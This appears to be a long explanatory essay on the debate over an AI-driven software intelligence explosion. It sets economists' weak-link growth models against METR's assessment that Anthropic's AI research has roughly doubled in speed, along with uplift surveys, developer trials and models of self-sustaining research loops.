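*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* treats this disagreement among experts as a reason to collect new evidence, some of which would be fairly simple to produce. An AI company could give otherwise similar research teams different amounts of compute for several months and compare what they discovered. If a team with a tenth of the chips made nearly as much progress, the compute objection would look much weaker. If it made only a tenth as much progress, adding millions of artificial researchers to the same chips would probably achieve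 little.

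## The economists' case that the wider economy would change slowly

Even if the loop works and AI systems surpass people at most mental work within a few years, many economists would expect the economy to grow only a little faster for a decade or two. One of them, Charles Jones of Stanford University, calls AI probably the most transformative technology of the modern era in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), and thinks it could well speed up growth. But he expects the change to come slowly, because nearly everything the economy produces also depends on work that AI can't yet do.

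Jones starts from the historical record. US income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, as Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) explains in summarizing his argument. Electricity, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics and the internet all arrived during that time, and none of them changed the long-run rate. A desktop computer now has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner is nowhere near 100 million times as productive. It may have taken all these inventions just to keep growth at 2%, in which case AI could be the next in the series.

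### The weak-link model

A weak link is a step that cannot be sped up and so limits the output of the whole process. The standard example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 because a rubber seal failed in the cold, a failure that better engines would not have prevented.

Aghion, Jones and Jones applied this idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). They treat the economy as many tasks, some done by people and some by machines, with an elasticity of substitution below 1, so that plenty of one task can't make up for a shortage of another. When machines take over a task, it becomes cheaper, but people don't buy enough more of it to offset the lower price, so its share of spending falls, as happened with farming. A growing share of spending goes to whatever machines can't yet do, which economists call Baumol's cost disease. Growth then depends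 on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". In one of their examples, machines take over a fixed fraction of the remaining human tasks every year until they do almost everything. Growth stays steady throughout, and workers still earn about two-thirds of all income.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, put numbers on the argument. Software makes up about 2% of US output. If AI made it free and unlimited and nothing else changed, total output would rise by only about 2%, because a builder with unlimited software still needs bricks and bricklayers. Their formula is:

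new output ÷ old output = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Here s is the share of the economy that becomes free, and σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. At σ = 0.5 the exponent is 1, so the formula gives 1 / 0.98, or about 1.02, for software. The table applies the formula to larger parts of the economy. Jones and Tonetti count cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely on a computer, as a third of output.

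| Elasticity of substitution | Free software (2% of output) | Free cognitive work (a third) | 95% of the economy free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | +0.9% | +19% | 3.6 times as much output |
| 0.5 | +2% | +50% | 20 times |
| 0.75 | +6% | +238% | 8,000 times |
| 1 | No limit | No limit | No limit |

Jones and Tonetti use a value of 0.3, so their draft estimates that unlimited free cognitive work would raise output by 18%. With a value of 0.75, output would more than triple, so the argument depends heavily on a number that economists find hard to measure. The calculation also assumes that the rest of the economy stays the same, so former programmers don't take up other work and free cognitive work doesn't lead to better machines or medicines.

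### Clinical trials, building sites and permits

Suppose a new drug takes ten years to reach patients, two for discovery and eight for testing and approval. An AI that found the right molecule in an afternoon would cut the wait only to eight years. To learn whether a drug helps people live five years longer, researchers have to wait five years. Other physical experiments also take time, since researchers have to wait for cells and crops to grow. El País' *¿El último invento del ser humano?* adds that a company also has to manufacture the drug at scale.

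But slow clinical trials limit how quickly each new drug is developed more than they limit how many succeed. Most drugs that enter trials fail. If AI picked better candidates, the same number of trials would yield more successful drugs, even if no trial finished sooner.

Construction combines physical work with the need for permission. Mounk, in his interview with Garicano for Persuasion, recalls Sam Altman pointing out of a hotel window in about 2018 and predicting that robots would be building homes there within three to five years. That didn't happen. Mounk thinks the main obstacle is permission, because people know how to build homes but must get past zoning laws, regulators and neighbours. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* also gives construction as an example of essential work that has proved hard to make more efficient. Unlike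 the other weak links, regulation is something a government could remove if the rewards were large enough, though it could also add more.

Businesses also have to learn how to use a new technology. El País points out that foreign delegations used to visit Henry Ford's factories because much of what made the factories work was in the workers' routines and couldn't be copied from blueprints. In testimony to the US Senate, Rinehart (2026) cited the economic historian Paul David, who called the switch to electric factories "a long-delayed and far from automatic business". Edison was experimenting with electric light in the 1870s, but electricity took about fifty more years to transform American industry.

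### How quickly growth could rise

The calculation about free software covers a single change. Jones and Tonetti also simulate the decades ahead, with AI automating research as well as production, so that automation leads to new ideas, which lead to more automation. They run two main versions of the model.

In Jones and Tonetti's cautious version, machines keep improving relative to people at the pace of American private business since 1950. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are just 13% higher than they would have been without any acceleration. In the fast version, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040, and income in the equations becomes infinite before 2060. If a few essential tasks always need people, however, growth eventually falls back towards the rate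 at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year.

So a leading model of slow change can also produce an explosion. Jones and Tonetti regard the two versions as extremes and expect something in between. Their historical data are also shaky. To estimate how much work machines had taken over since 1950, they asked ChatGPT to go through lists of tasks and judge when each was automated, a step they call "heroic". If the true rate was half what ChatGPT reported, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

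Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) finds even the fast version too slow. It forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, on the grounds that automation will come sooner than Jones is willing to consider. Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) used the same figure as the threshold for "explosive" growth in world output, a rate at which the economy doubles in under three years. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a newer model by Davidson and others in which growth can keep accelerating despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. Both sides accept that weak links exist but disagree about how quickly AI will remove them.

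### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the Nobel laureate William Nordhaus looks in economic data for early signs of explosive growth. He reasons that this could happen if computers and software can easily replace labour. Investment would then flow into information technology until the economy consisted mostly of information capital producing more of itself. In his example, where the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 1.25 and capital improves by 10% a year, growth takes about 70 years to become explosive.

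Nordhaus defined a singularity as economic growth above 20% a year and ran six tests, mostly on US data up to about 2015.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour (elasticity above 1) | Unclear; the elasticity is close to 1 |
| Productivity growth speeds up | No; about 1% a year in 2000–2014, well below its 1950s peak |
| Capital takes a rising share of income | Yes, but it would not reach 80% until about 2100 |
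| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | No |
| Information technology makes up more of all capital | Yes, but it is more than a century from dominating |
| Unmeasured gains from computing appear in other industries | No |

He concluded that the singularity was not near. But he found some evidence that information capital replaces other inputs more easily than capital in general does, with an elasticity above 1. If that were true across the economy, the weak-link model would no longer imply a ceiling on growth. These estimates measure substitution between broad inputs such as capital and labour, while Jones and Tonetti's 0.3 measures substitution between individual tasks, so the two findings don't directly contradict each other.

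The tests use data from before today's language models, and extending slow trends can't predict a sudden break. Capital's share of income may also be a poor warning sign. In one case of Jones and Tonetti's fast version, growth explodes while capital's share stays near 37%. In their cautious version, an economy heading for an explosion looks the same for 75 years as one heading for stagnation. Steady figures are therefore evidence against an explosion in the next few years, but weak evidence about later decades.

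Nordhaus himself saw why AI might not follow the pattern. Cutting the number of pilots in an aircraft from two to one doubles the output per pilot, but cutting it to none removes labour from the calculation.

### What economists forecast

The best-known low estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In early 2024 he calculated that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade, or under 1% in total. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his assumptions and got 0.7 points a year, or about 7% in total. Acemoglu's method adds up the savings from having AI do existing tasks more cheaply. Tyler Cowen of George Mason University objects, in Hindustan Times' *Meet the world’s top AI-pilled economists*, that this makes the gains look small by assuming that AI won't do anything new. Acemoglu's estimate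 is also now mainly of historical interest, because AI could do much less when he made it.

A more recent survey by Basil Halperin of the University of Virginia and his colleagues asked people to imagine that by 2030 AI could match or surpass the cleverest humans. Even then, the median academic economist expected the US economy to grow by 3.5% in 2050, and the median AI researcher expected 5.3%. At those rates the economy would double in about 20 and 13 years respectively, compared with 35 years at 2%. Such growth would be fast by historical standards, but far from explosive.

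So far the productivity figures look more like the economists' forecasts. Noah Smith, who writes the economics blog Noahpinion, described recent US productivity growth in 2026 as "decently robust" but nothing amazing. Hindustan Times reports that Imas, who tracks studies on AI and productivity, sees encouraging small-scale gains but little sign of a large effect on the whole economy. By contrast, Anton Korinek and Patrick McKelvey estimate that America's "AI GDP", a measure of what the AI sector produces, grew by more than 2,000% in both 2024 and 2025. If their measure is right, one part of the economy can grow more than twentyfold in a year without much effect on the total, as the weak-link model predicts.

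### What interest rates should show

Financial markets offer another test, because people who expect explosive growth have reason to act before it comes. Someone who expects to be ten times richer in 20 years has little reason to save, and a company that expects huge returns has every reason to borrow. With fewer savers and more borrowers, real interest rates (rates after inflation) should rise early. A standard formula is:

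real interest rate = impatience + θ × expected growth

Impatience is how much people prefer having money now rather than later, and θ (theta) measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to them as they get richer. With impatience at 1% and θ at 1, growth of 2% implies a real interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% implies 31%.

In 2023 Halperin, Trevor Chow and Zachary Mazlish used this reasoning to argue that investors did not expect transformative AI soon. They noted that fear of extinction should also push rates up, since people have less reason to save for a future that may not come. In 2025 the US government's 30-year inflation-protected bonds paid roughly 2.5% a year above inflation. That rate is consistent with ordinary growth and would be far too low if investors were confident of explosive growth.

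The test is much worse at detecting smaller probabilities. Suppose investors see a 10% chance of explosive growth within the life of a 30-year bond. Explosive growth would make them so rich that the bond's payout would hardly matter to them, so they pay about 10% less for the bond today. Over 30 years, that raises the yield by only about a third of a percentage point, which a change in government borrowing could easily hide. Even a 50% chance would add only 2.3 points. Economists also don't all agree that rates would rise. Nordhaus expects real interest rates to fall to zero as superintelligent capital accumulates.

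### Does more intelligence help?

Dario Amodei accepts much of the economists' reasoning. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he borrowed a concept from economics and proposed studying the "marginal returns to intelligence", or how much extra intelligence helps with a given task. He also listed other factors that limit progress: the slow pace of the physical world, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, human laws and habits, and the laws of physics.

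Amodei expects these limits to hold for less time than the economists do. He argued that a clever enough system could design more informative experiments, or find laboratory methods that replace slow tests on animals. He also argued that clinical trials take so long partly because most drugs barely work, and that very effective ones get through faster, as the Covid vaccines did. He therefore predicted that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. His January 2026 essay suggested that economic growth of 10% to 20% a year might be possible. The lower figure is close to the growth rate for 2040 in Jones and Tonetti's fast version, and the higher one would meet Nordhaus's definition of a singularity.

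Others think extra intelligence stops helping sooner. Smith quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who compares improving intelligence to making a ball rounder, where further work changes little once the ball is nearly a perfect sphere. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, because the outcomes depend so much on chance. If they are right, superintelligence would be extraordinary at mathematics but only slightly better than a good human adviser at many other things.

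Smith thinks AI could still raise productivity enormously because people can build more of it, whereas the supply of human minds depends on birth rates, which are falling. An economy can add cognitive work by investing part of its output in data centres that run AI, much as it invests in machines.

### Robots

Most of the weak links in Jones's model are manual tasks, so capable robots would remove many of them. Jones considers AI that does all cognitive work and, with advanced robots, all physical work. If robots could also build robots, investment could also increase the supply of physical labour. Smith wrote in autumn 2026 that robotics looked "conquerable" with the kind of AI that already exists.

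Robots would do less about the other limits. They could run laboratories all night and lay bricks, but they couldn't shorten a five-year trial or grant planning permission. Conversable Economist notes that AI won't create land or natural resources either. Nordhaus is less worried about materials and energy, because technology can reduce how much of them each product needs. He estimates that the energy needed for a calculation has fallen about ten-trillion-fold since the early computer ENIAC. The materials needed to build a house are unlikely to fall nearly as much.

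### Why adoption can come in jumps

Smith also questions the smooth curves in growth models. In Noahpinion he argues that a technology often has little effect until it becomes useful enough to adopt. Productivity then rises very fast where people use it, but soon levels off. He cites research that found this pattern in electrification and computer-controlled machinery, and describes the result as many "little local Singularities".

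A self-driving lorry that needs a driver on board for emergencies saves hardly any wages, while a slightly better one that needs no driver saves them all. Steady progress in AI could therefore leave productivity figures almost unchanged for years and then raise them sharply, so today's stable figures are weaker evidence for gradual change than they appear.

National figures would move more sharply if more industries crossed their thresholds together. Electricity reached factories, farms and homes at different times, so many local jumps added up to a fairly smooth national curve. An AI company can release a better model to every industry on the same day, but the jumps would still be spread out because each industry would have its own rules, equipment and habits to change.

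Some effects of AI might also arrive well before rapid growth. Conversable Economist suggests that longer, healthier lives could matter more to people than any rise in output. Jones warns that harm could come early too, because an attacker needs to break only one link in a chain. An AI that was superhuman only at software engineering might add little to output but could still help someone hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

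## How much AI speeds up AI research today

AI companies hold nearly all the data on how much AI speeds up their research, so outsiders have mostly had to rely on the companies' own claims. The main exception is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the difference. Anthropic's own staff report an uplift of about 12 times. The two figures may well be compatible, because even a modest acceleration requires a large uplift.

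### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. The staff conducted about 15 interviews and examined internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, algorithmic efficiency, headcount, lines of code and spending on AI agents. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

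The main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani quote METR as finding that the company gained as much on benchmarks in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025.

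The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. It allows for noise in the scores but assumes that METR made the right choices in analysing them, such as which models to include and where the old trend ends. Bot Mutiny reports that other choices give estimates from 1.1, which would leave almost no acceleration to explain, to 2.9.

METR judges overall that progress on "well-specified tasks" has roughly doubled in speed, though it would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The staff who worked on the project disagreed, but most came to accept the doubling. They had reason to be wary, because progress depends heavily on growth in compute and improvements get harder to find. Doubling the overall speed therefore requires a large increase in some input other than compute.

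METR is confident that the missing input was not training compute, which did not start growing faster. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, this agrees with the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues calculated for the effect of AI alone. METR thinks that other causes played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began, and that AI's share has grown since. Anthropic's staff said that AI helps mainly as an assistant to researchers and makes few contributions entirely by itself, though METR saw signs that this would soon change.

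METR also looked for bottlenecks that might stop progress over the next 12 months and found no significant ones in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data. This part of the assessment bears most directly on the economists' doubts, but METR is not confident in it. Its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detailed information, so another month of data might have changed it again.

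Readers can't check most of this reasoning. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, including METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argues that the details are commercially sensitive and would give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. METR says the public now has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal, and that even the researchers who saw everything could interpret much of the evidence in several ways.

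### Other explanations for the doubling

The acceleration first became visible in April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview scored well above the trend line of Anthropic's earlier models. With only one such model, the estimated size of the acceleration depended heavily on when the new trend was assumed to start. According to Anthropic's system card (the technical report that accompanies a model), growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, or 1.9-fold, if the new trend started with Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, more than 4-fold, if it started with the next Opus model.

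Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suggested that Mythos may have been a single outlier, perhaps due to an unusually large increase in compute. Anthropic denied at the time that AI had caused the jump. It credited advances by human researchers, according to a summary of its analysis, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. The summary adds that most benchmarks were too easy for Mythos, which made its score less certain.

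METR had more evidence. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models that METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the unreleased models rule out the argument that Mythos was a one-time jump and that the pace has not changed since. He thinks someone could still argue this from Anthropic's public models alone.

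They make it less likely. A one-time jump would raise the trend line for all later models without changing its slope, whereas a lasting acceleration would make the line steeper. Telling the two apart requires several models released after the jump, and METR had only about six months of them. However, METR's finding about training compute counts against Todd's suggestion, at least as an explanation for the whole period.

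An unusually slow baseline could also exaggerate the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thinks Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the company's normal rate was 25% higher than METR measured, the acceleration would be about 1.5 instead of 1.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may understate what its models could do, in which case the company started from a higher level and its progress has accelerated less than it seems. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the other companies' scores a poor guide to real progress and Anthropic's own trend the better measure. The public version does not settle which explanation is right.

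Benchmark tuning could also work in the opposite direction, because if Anthropic has recently put more effort into the kinds of task that benchmarks contain, its scores would rise faster than its models' usefulness. METR acknowledges that the AECI favours tasks a computer or language model can grade, and that it doesn't know how far the acceleration extends to messier work. But METR also found some evidence that the index has at times understated growth in real-world effects.

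Epoch AI's public index offers a partial check. It rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year, compared with Epoch's average of 14 points a year since September 2024. The best public models have therefore improved only slightly faster than that average, not close to twice as fast.

This doesn't refute METR, because the public index leaves out unreleased models and the rate quoted here follows whichever company is in the lead. Anthropic could double its speed while catching up with a competitor, and the leading score would hardly move. The two indices also use different benchmarks, so their points aren't exactly equivalent. But if Anthropic keeps improving at its new rate, its releases should eventually push the public index above its trend. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models, which delays that test.

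Epoch AI has also studied whether progress in AI capabilities in general has accelerated. It fitted several kinds of curve to data from 2023 onwards and compared how well each predicted results that it had held back. Three of its four measures (the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks) showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two straight lines described the data best, one for ordinary language models and one for reasoning models, which companies train to work through a problem step by step before answering. Reasoning models brought a one-time jump in scores and then a trend two to three times as steep. Progress may not have accelerated on tasks whose results are hard to verify.

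That acceleration began in 2024, when AI could do far less AI research than it can now. Human researchers had found a better way to train models, and progress was faster for at least a couple of years. A steeper line on a graph is therefore weak evidence that AI is improving itself. The new training method could also help explain a slow baseline, because Anthropic released no reasoning model until February 2025, about halfway through the period that METR used. But Anthropic's AECI scores showed no obvious bend at that point and rose in nearly a straight line until Mythos Preview.

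### Anthropic's own measurements

Anthropic reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the code the company merges, and that a typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The amount per engineer had been constant for the company's first four years. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and rose faster in 2026 as models became able to work alone for longer. Anthropic calls the 8-fold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code regardless of quality.

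The 52-fold speed-up that Mythos Preview achieved on Anthropic's training-code test is even harder to translate into an overall research speed-up. It shows that the model is very good at making one program faster, but that task takes up only part of an engineer's week, so we can't infer from the test how much sooner the next Claude will be ready.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which is meant to cover the rest of the job. It classifies the company's AI research by how much of the work Claude does. The share that Claude "leads", with people supervising, rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Todd in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and may have automated nearly all of it by the end of that year.

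Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so an error in how Claude judges research would affect the whole index. Leading a piece of work is also different from doing it well or doing it faster. The last tasks to be automated may determine the pace of research, in which case the index could reach 90% without a comparable rise in speed.

Anthropic also asks its staff how much more they get done with AI. The answers have risen from about 4 times with Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026 to about 6 times with Mythos 5 and about 12 times with the best internal model in October. The October figure comes from informal polls on Slack. Infobae reports that METR considers the polls very weak evidence, because people gave little thought to their answers and an individual's productivity isn't the same as the company's.

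In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) made similar complaints about an earlier survey. It objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and Anthropic's framing of the questions, and concluded that the results provided little evidence about the level of risk.

The claim of a 4-fold uplift also met with disbelief when it appeared. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that, taken literally, the claim means Anthropic would be equally happy to keep its AI or to give it up and have its technical staff do everything four times as fast, including meetings, reading and thinking as well as coding. It calls this very unlikely. A person who now writes a program in a quarter of the time may truthfully answer "four times" to a survey, even if their work as a whole has sped up far less.

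Anthropic's estimates of overall acceleration have been much lower, but they too have risen. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI had significantly sped up its research but had not yet doubled its speed. Anthropic had become less sure of this because its models were scoring too high on its most concrete tests for the tests to detect improvement. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5 in September gave an acceleration of at least 1.5, and the one for Haiku 5.5 in October gave about 1.7. METR got 1.9, mainly because it added newer, unreleased models.

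METR thinks Anthropic's public risk report in August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outside reviewers rarely conclude that a company has understated what its AI did, and this conclusion is hard to reconcile with the idea that Anthropic always exaggerates.

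The August report also differs from the system cards in comparing progress with what it would have been without AI, rather than with past progress. If ideas are getting harder to find, progress without AI would have slowed, so AI could be contributing more than a comparison with the past suggests. In November McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the speed of its progress "in the coming weeks".

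### Trials with software developers

A better way to measure uplift is to time people doing the same kind of work with and without AI. METR did this in early 2025 with 16 experienced programmers working on large open-source projects they knew well. The programmers listed 246 tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one.

The tasks took the programmers 19% longer with AI. They had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still thought it had saved 20%. They spent time writing instructions, waiting for answers and correcting code that was nearly right, apparently without noticing how long this took.

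The measured slowdown is out of date, because the programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are far weaker than current models. They also worked on projects where an expert needed little help. But the 16 experts thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, and that is still a reason to distrust surveys. Anthropic's staff could likewise be wrong about how much AI speeds up their work.

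In February, METR (2026) reported new data from a larger trial that began in August 2025. Programmers from the original trial now finished their tasks in 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited programmers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so neither result rules out zero effect.

By then the method had become unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for half of their tasks. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. Those are probably the tasks on which AI saves the most time. Suppose AI cuts one task from ten hours to two and leaves another at ten. If the programmer submits only the second task, the trial will show no benefit. METR therefore thought the true speed-up was probably larger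 than its estimates, but it could not tell by how much.

Without a usable trial, METR went back to surveying people. In its May 2026 survey, METR (2026) asked separately about speed and about the value of the work done. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question. Much of what people do faster with AI is presumably work they would otherwise have skipped as not worth the trouble. Respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times in March 2027. METR's own staff gave lower answers than other respondents, perhaps because they knew about the trial.

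### Why eight times the code is not eight times the research

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, has tried to work out what Anthropic's 8-fold increase in code implies for research. He assumes that a line of code is as useful as it was before 2025, and that researchers spend half their time coding and the other half on work that coding agents don't speed up, such as reading, planning and interpreting results.

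His central estimate uses a Cobb-Douglas formula that gives equal weight to coding and everything else. If coding rises 8-fold and everything else stays the same, output rises by a factor of 2.83, the square root of 8. A researcher with 8 times the code can run more experiments and build better tools, but has no more time to decide which experiments are worthwhile.

Kwa found an uplift above 2 in every economic model he tried. This minimum is surprisingly high, and it counts only the help from coding agents. If Claude also speeds up reading or analyzing results, the total uplift is higher.

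The floor depends on Kwa's assumption about the quality of the code. An AI can produce hundreds of lines where a person would have written fifty, and engineers may keep code they would once have thought too trivial to write. If each line is worth half as much as before, 8 times as much code is worth only 4 times as much, and the uplift falls from 2.83 to 2. The share of time spent coding matters about as much. At 30% the original calculation gives 1.9, and at 70% it gives 4.3. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with him, and that Claude checked his mathematics but no other person has.

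His estimate also covers only the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic's models have improved considerably since then, so the estimate doesn't contradict the 12-fold uplift that staff reported in October, but it suggests that their 4-fold figure from the spring was somewhat high.

### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

Kwa starts with what researchers produce. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) instead starts with METR's estimate that progress has doubled in speed and asks how much uplift would be needed to cause that. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment and has seen only the public version. Her reasoning has three steps.

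1. If training compute grows no faster than before, methods have to improve more than twice as fast to double the total. Suppose each used to contribute 5 points a year. To reach 20 points with compute still adding 5, methods must add 15, which is 3 times their old rate. If methods used to supply two-thirds of progress, they would need to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for uncertainty about METR's figure and about AI's share of it, and uses a range of 2 to 3.

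2. Cotra gives research labour and experiment compute equal weight in the Cobb-Douglas formula, so progress in methods rises with the square root of labour. To make methods improve 2 to 3 times as fast without more chips, labour must rise by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times.

3. Faster research also uses up the easy improvements sooner. An uplift of 4 to 9 would be enough to start the acceleration, but after several months the remaining ideas are harder, and it takes more labour to keep up the same speed. Cotra therefore suggests that the uplift today may be about 10.

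An uplift of 10 is a bigger gain than having ten times as many employees, because ten people have to coordinate and rarely get ten times as much done in an hour as one person. Cotra compares it to a time warp in which each researcher lives through ten days for every day outside. She doubts that hiring any number of people could have sped up Anthropic's research this much.

The following table reverses the first two steps to estimate overall progress from reported uplift. It assumes that methods and compute previously contributed equally, and it omits the growing difficulty of finding ideas, so the values in the last column are somewhat too high.

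| Source of the estimate | Uplift | Speed at which methods improve | Speed of overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's survey, March 2026 (value of work) | 2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Kwa, second quarter of 2026 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Anthropic's staff, Mythos Preview | 4 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Cotra, October 2026 | 10 | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| Anthropic's staff, October 2026 | 12 | 3.5 | 2.2 |

The estimates are more consistent than they first appear, as Cotra herself points out. A nearly threefold uplift in the spring would have made overall progress about 1.3 times as fast, which fits Anthropic's statement in August that the pace had not yet doubled. The 12-fold uplift that staff reported in October is about what a doubling would require. This agreement is encouraging, but Cotra was free to choose several of the assumptions, and the polls are the kind of evidence that METR's own trial showed to be unreliable.

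The second step is the weakest. The Google DeepMind researcher's guess implied a weight of 0.7 for compute, which leaves 0.3 for labour. With those weights, making methods improve 2.5 times as fast would take about 21 times the labour, well beyond what even Anthropic's staff report. If labour and compute were strong complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, no amount of extra labour could make methods improve more than twice as fast, or make overall progress more than 1.5 times as fast.

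If METR is right that the pace of progress has doubled and that AI is the main cause, compute must limit research less than some economists think. Labour may replace compute more easily than they expect, or AI may help researchers choose better experiments and so get more out of the same chips. But someone who is confident that compute is a tight bottleneck could conclude instead that METR has overestimated either the acceleration or AI's part in it. Most of the evidence is redacted, so it is hard to show that they are wrong.

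### Extending the trend

If the acceleration compounds, Cotra's "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence within a year. She thinks it is reasonable to expect by default that AI will speed researchers up more as it improves.

Compounding can lead to such an early date. Suppose that progress now runs at twice its old speed, and that the speed doubles again whenever models advance by what used to be a year's worth of progress. The next doubling takes 6 months, the one after it 3 months, then 6 weeks, and the whole series fits into a year. If instead each doubling requires twice as much progress as the last, starting with two years' worth, every doubling takes a year. Progress would still speed up enormously over a decade, but its speed would only double in the first year.

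Both versions fit a single observed doubling equally well. Choosing between them requires knowing whether the acceleration is itself increasing, and there is little public evidence on this. Anthropic's estimates rose from at least 1.5 in September to about 1.7 in October, and METR's was 1.9 in November. Part of that rise comes from adding models that already existed inside the company, so it doesn't measure how much the pace changed over those weeks. METR mentions signs that some growth rates have increased further in recent months, and lists them among the reasons its estimate might be too low.

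Forecasters' past underestimates are a reason to take the possibility of a substantial speedup seriously. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Mowshowitz says he changed his own views only slightly after reading METR's findings, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying much the same for months. He thinks anyone who changed their views a lot had been wrong not to believe the companies.

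## Estimates of whether the loop can sustain itself

AI could double the speed of Anthropic's progress without being able to sustain that progress by itself. Anthropic buys more chips and hires more people every year, and AI may mainly help it use them more productively. The loop is self-sustaining only if progress would keep speeding up after the supply of chips and people stopped growing. Several groups have tried to estimate whether it would, and they disagree widely.

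The most complete attempt to estimate whether the loop can sustain itself is *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Cunningham and colleagues published on 15 September 2026, seven weeks before METR's report on Anthropic.

### A graph of feedback loops

Cunningham and colleagues draw AI development as boxes connected by arrows. Each box is a quantity, such as the efficiency of algorithms or the capability of models. An arrow from one box to another means the first quantity helps produce the second. The number on the arrow is an elasticity, the percentage by which the second quantity rises when the first rises by 1%.

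In the core loop, more efficient algorithms produce more capable models, which then improve the algorithms further. The strength of the loop is the product of the elasticities of its steps, so a step with an elasticity of 0.5 halves every gain, wherever it comes in the loop.

A shorter loop runs directly from existing algorithms to new ones, because past discoveries can make the next one easier or harder. If the strengths of the two loops add up to more than 1, progress speeds up without outside help. At exactly 1 it stays exponential, and below 1 it gradually dies out.

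In the growth equation, the strength of the shorter loop is 1 − β, so the core loop has to be stronger than β. The same condition can be written as:

r × a × b > 1

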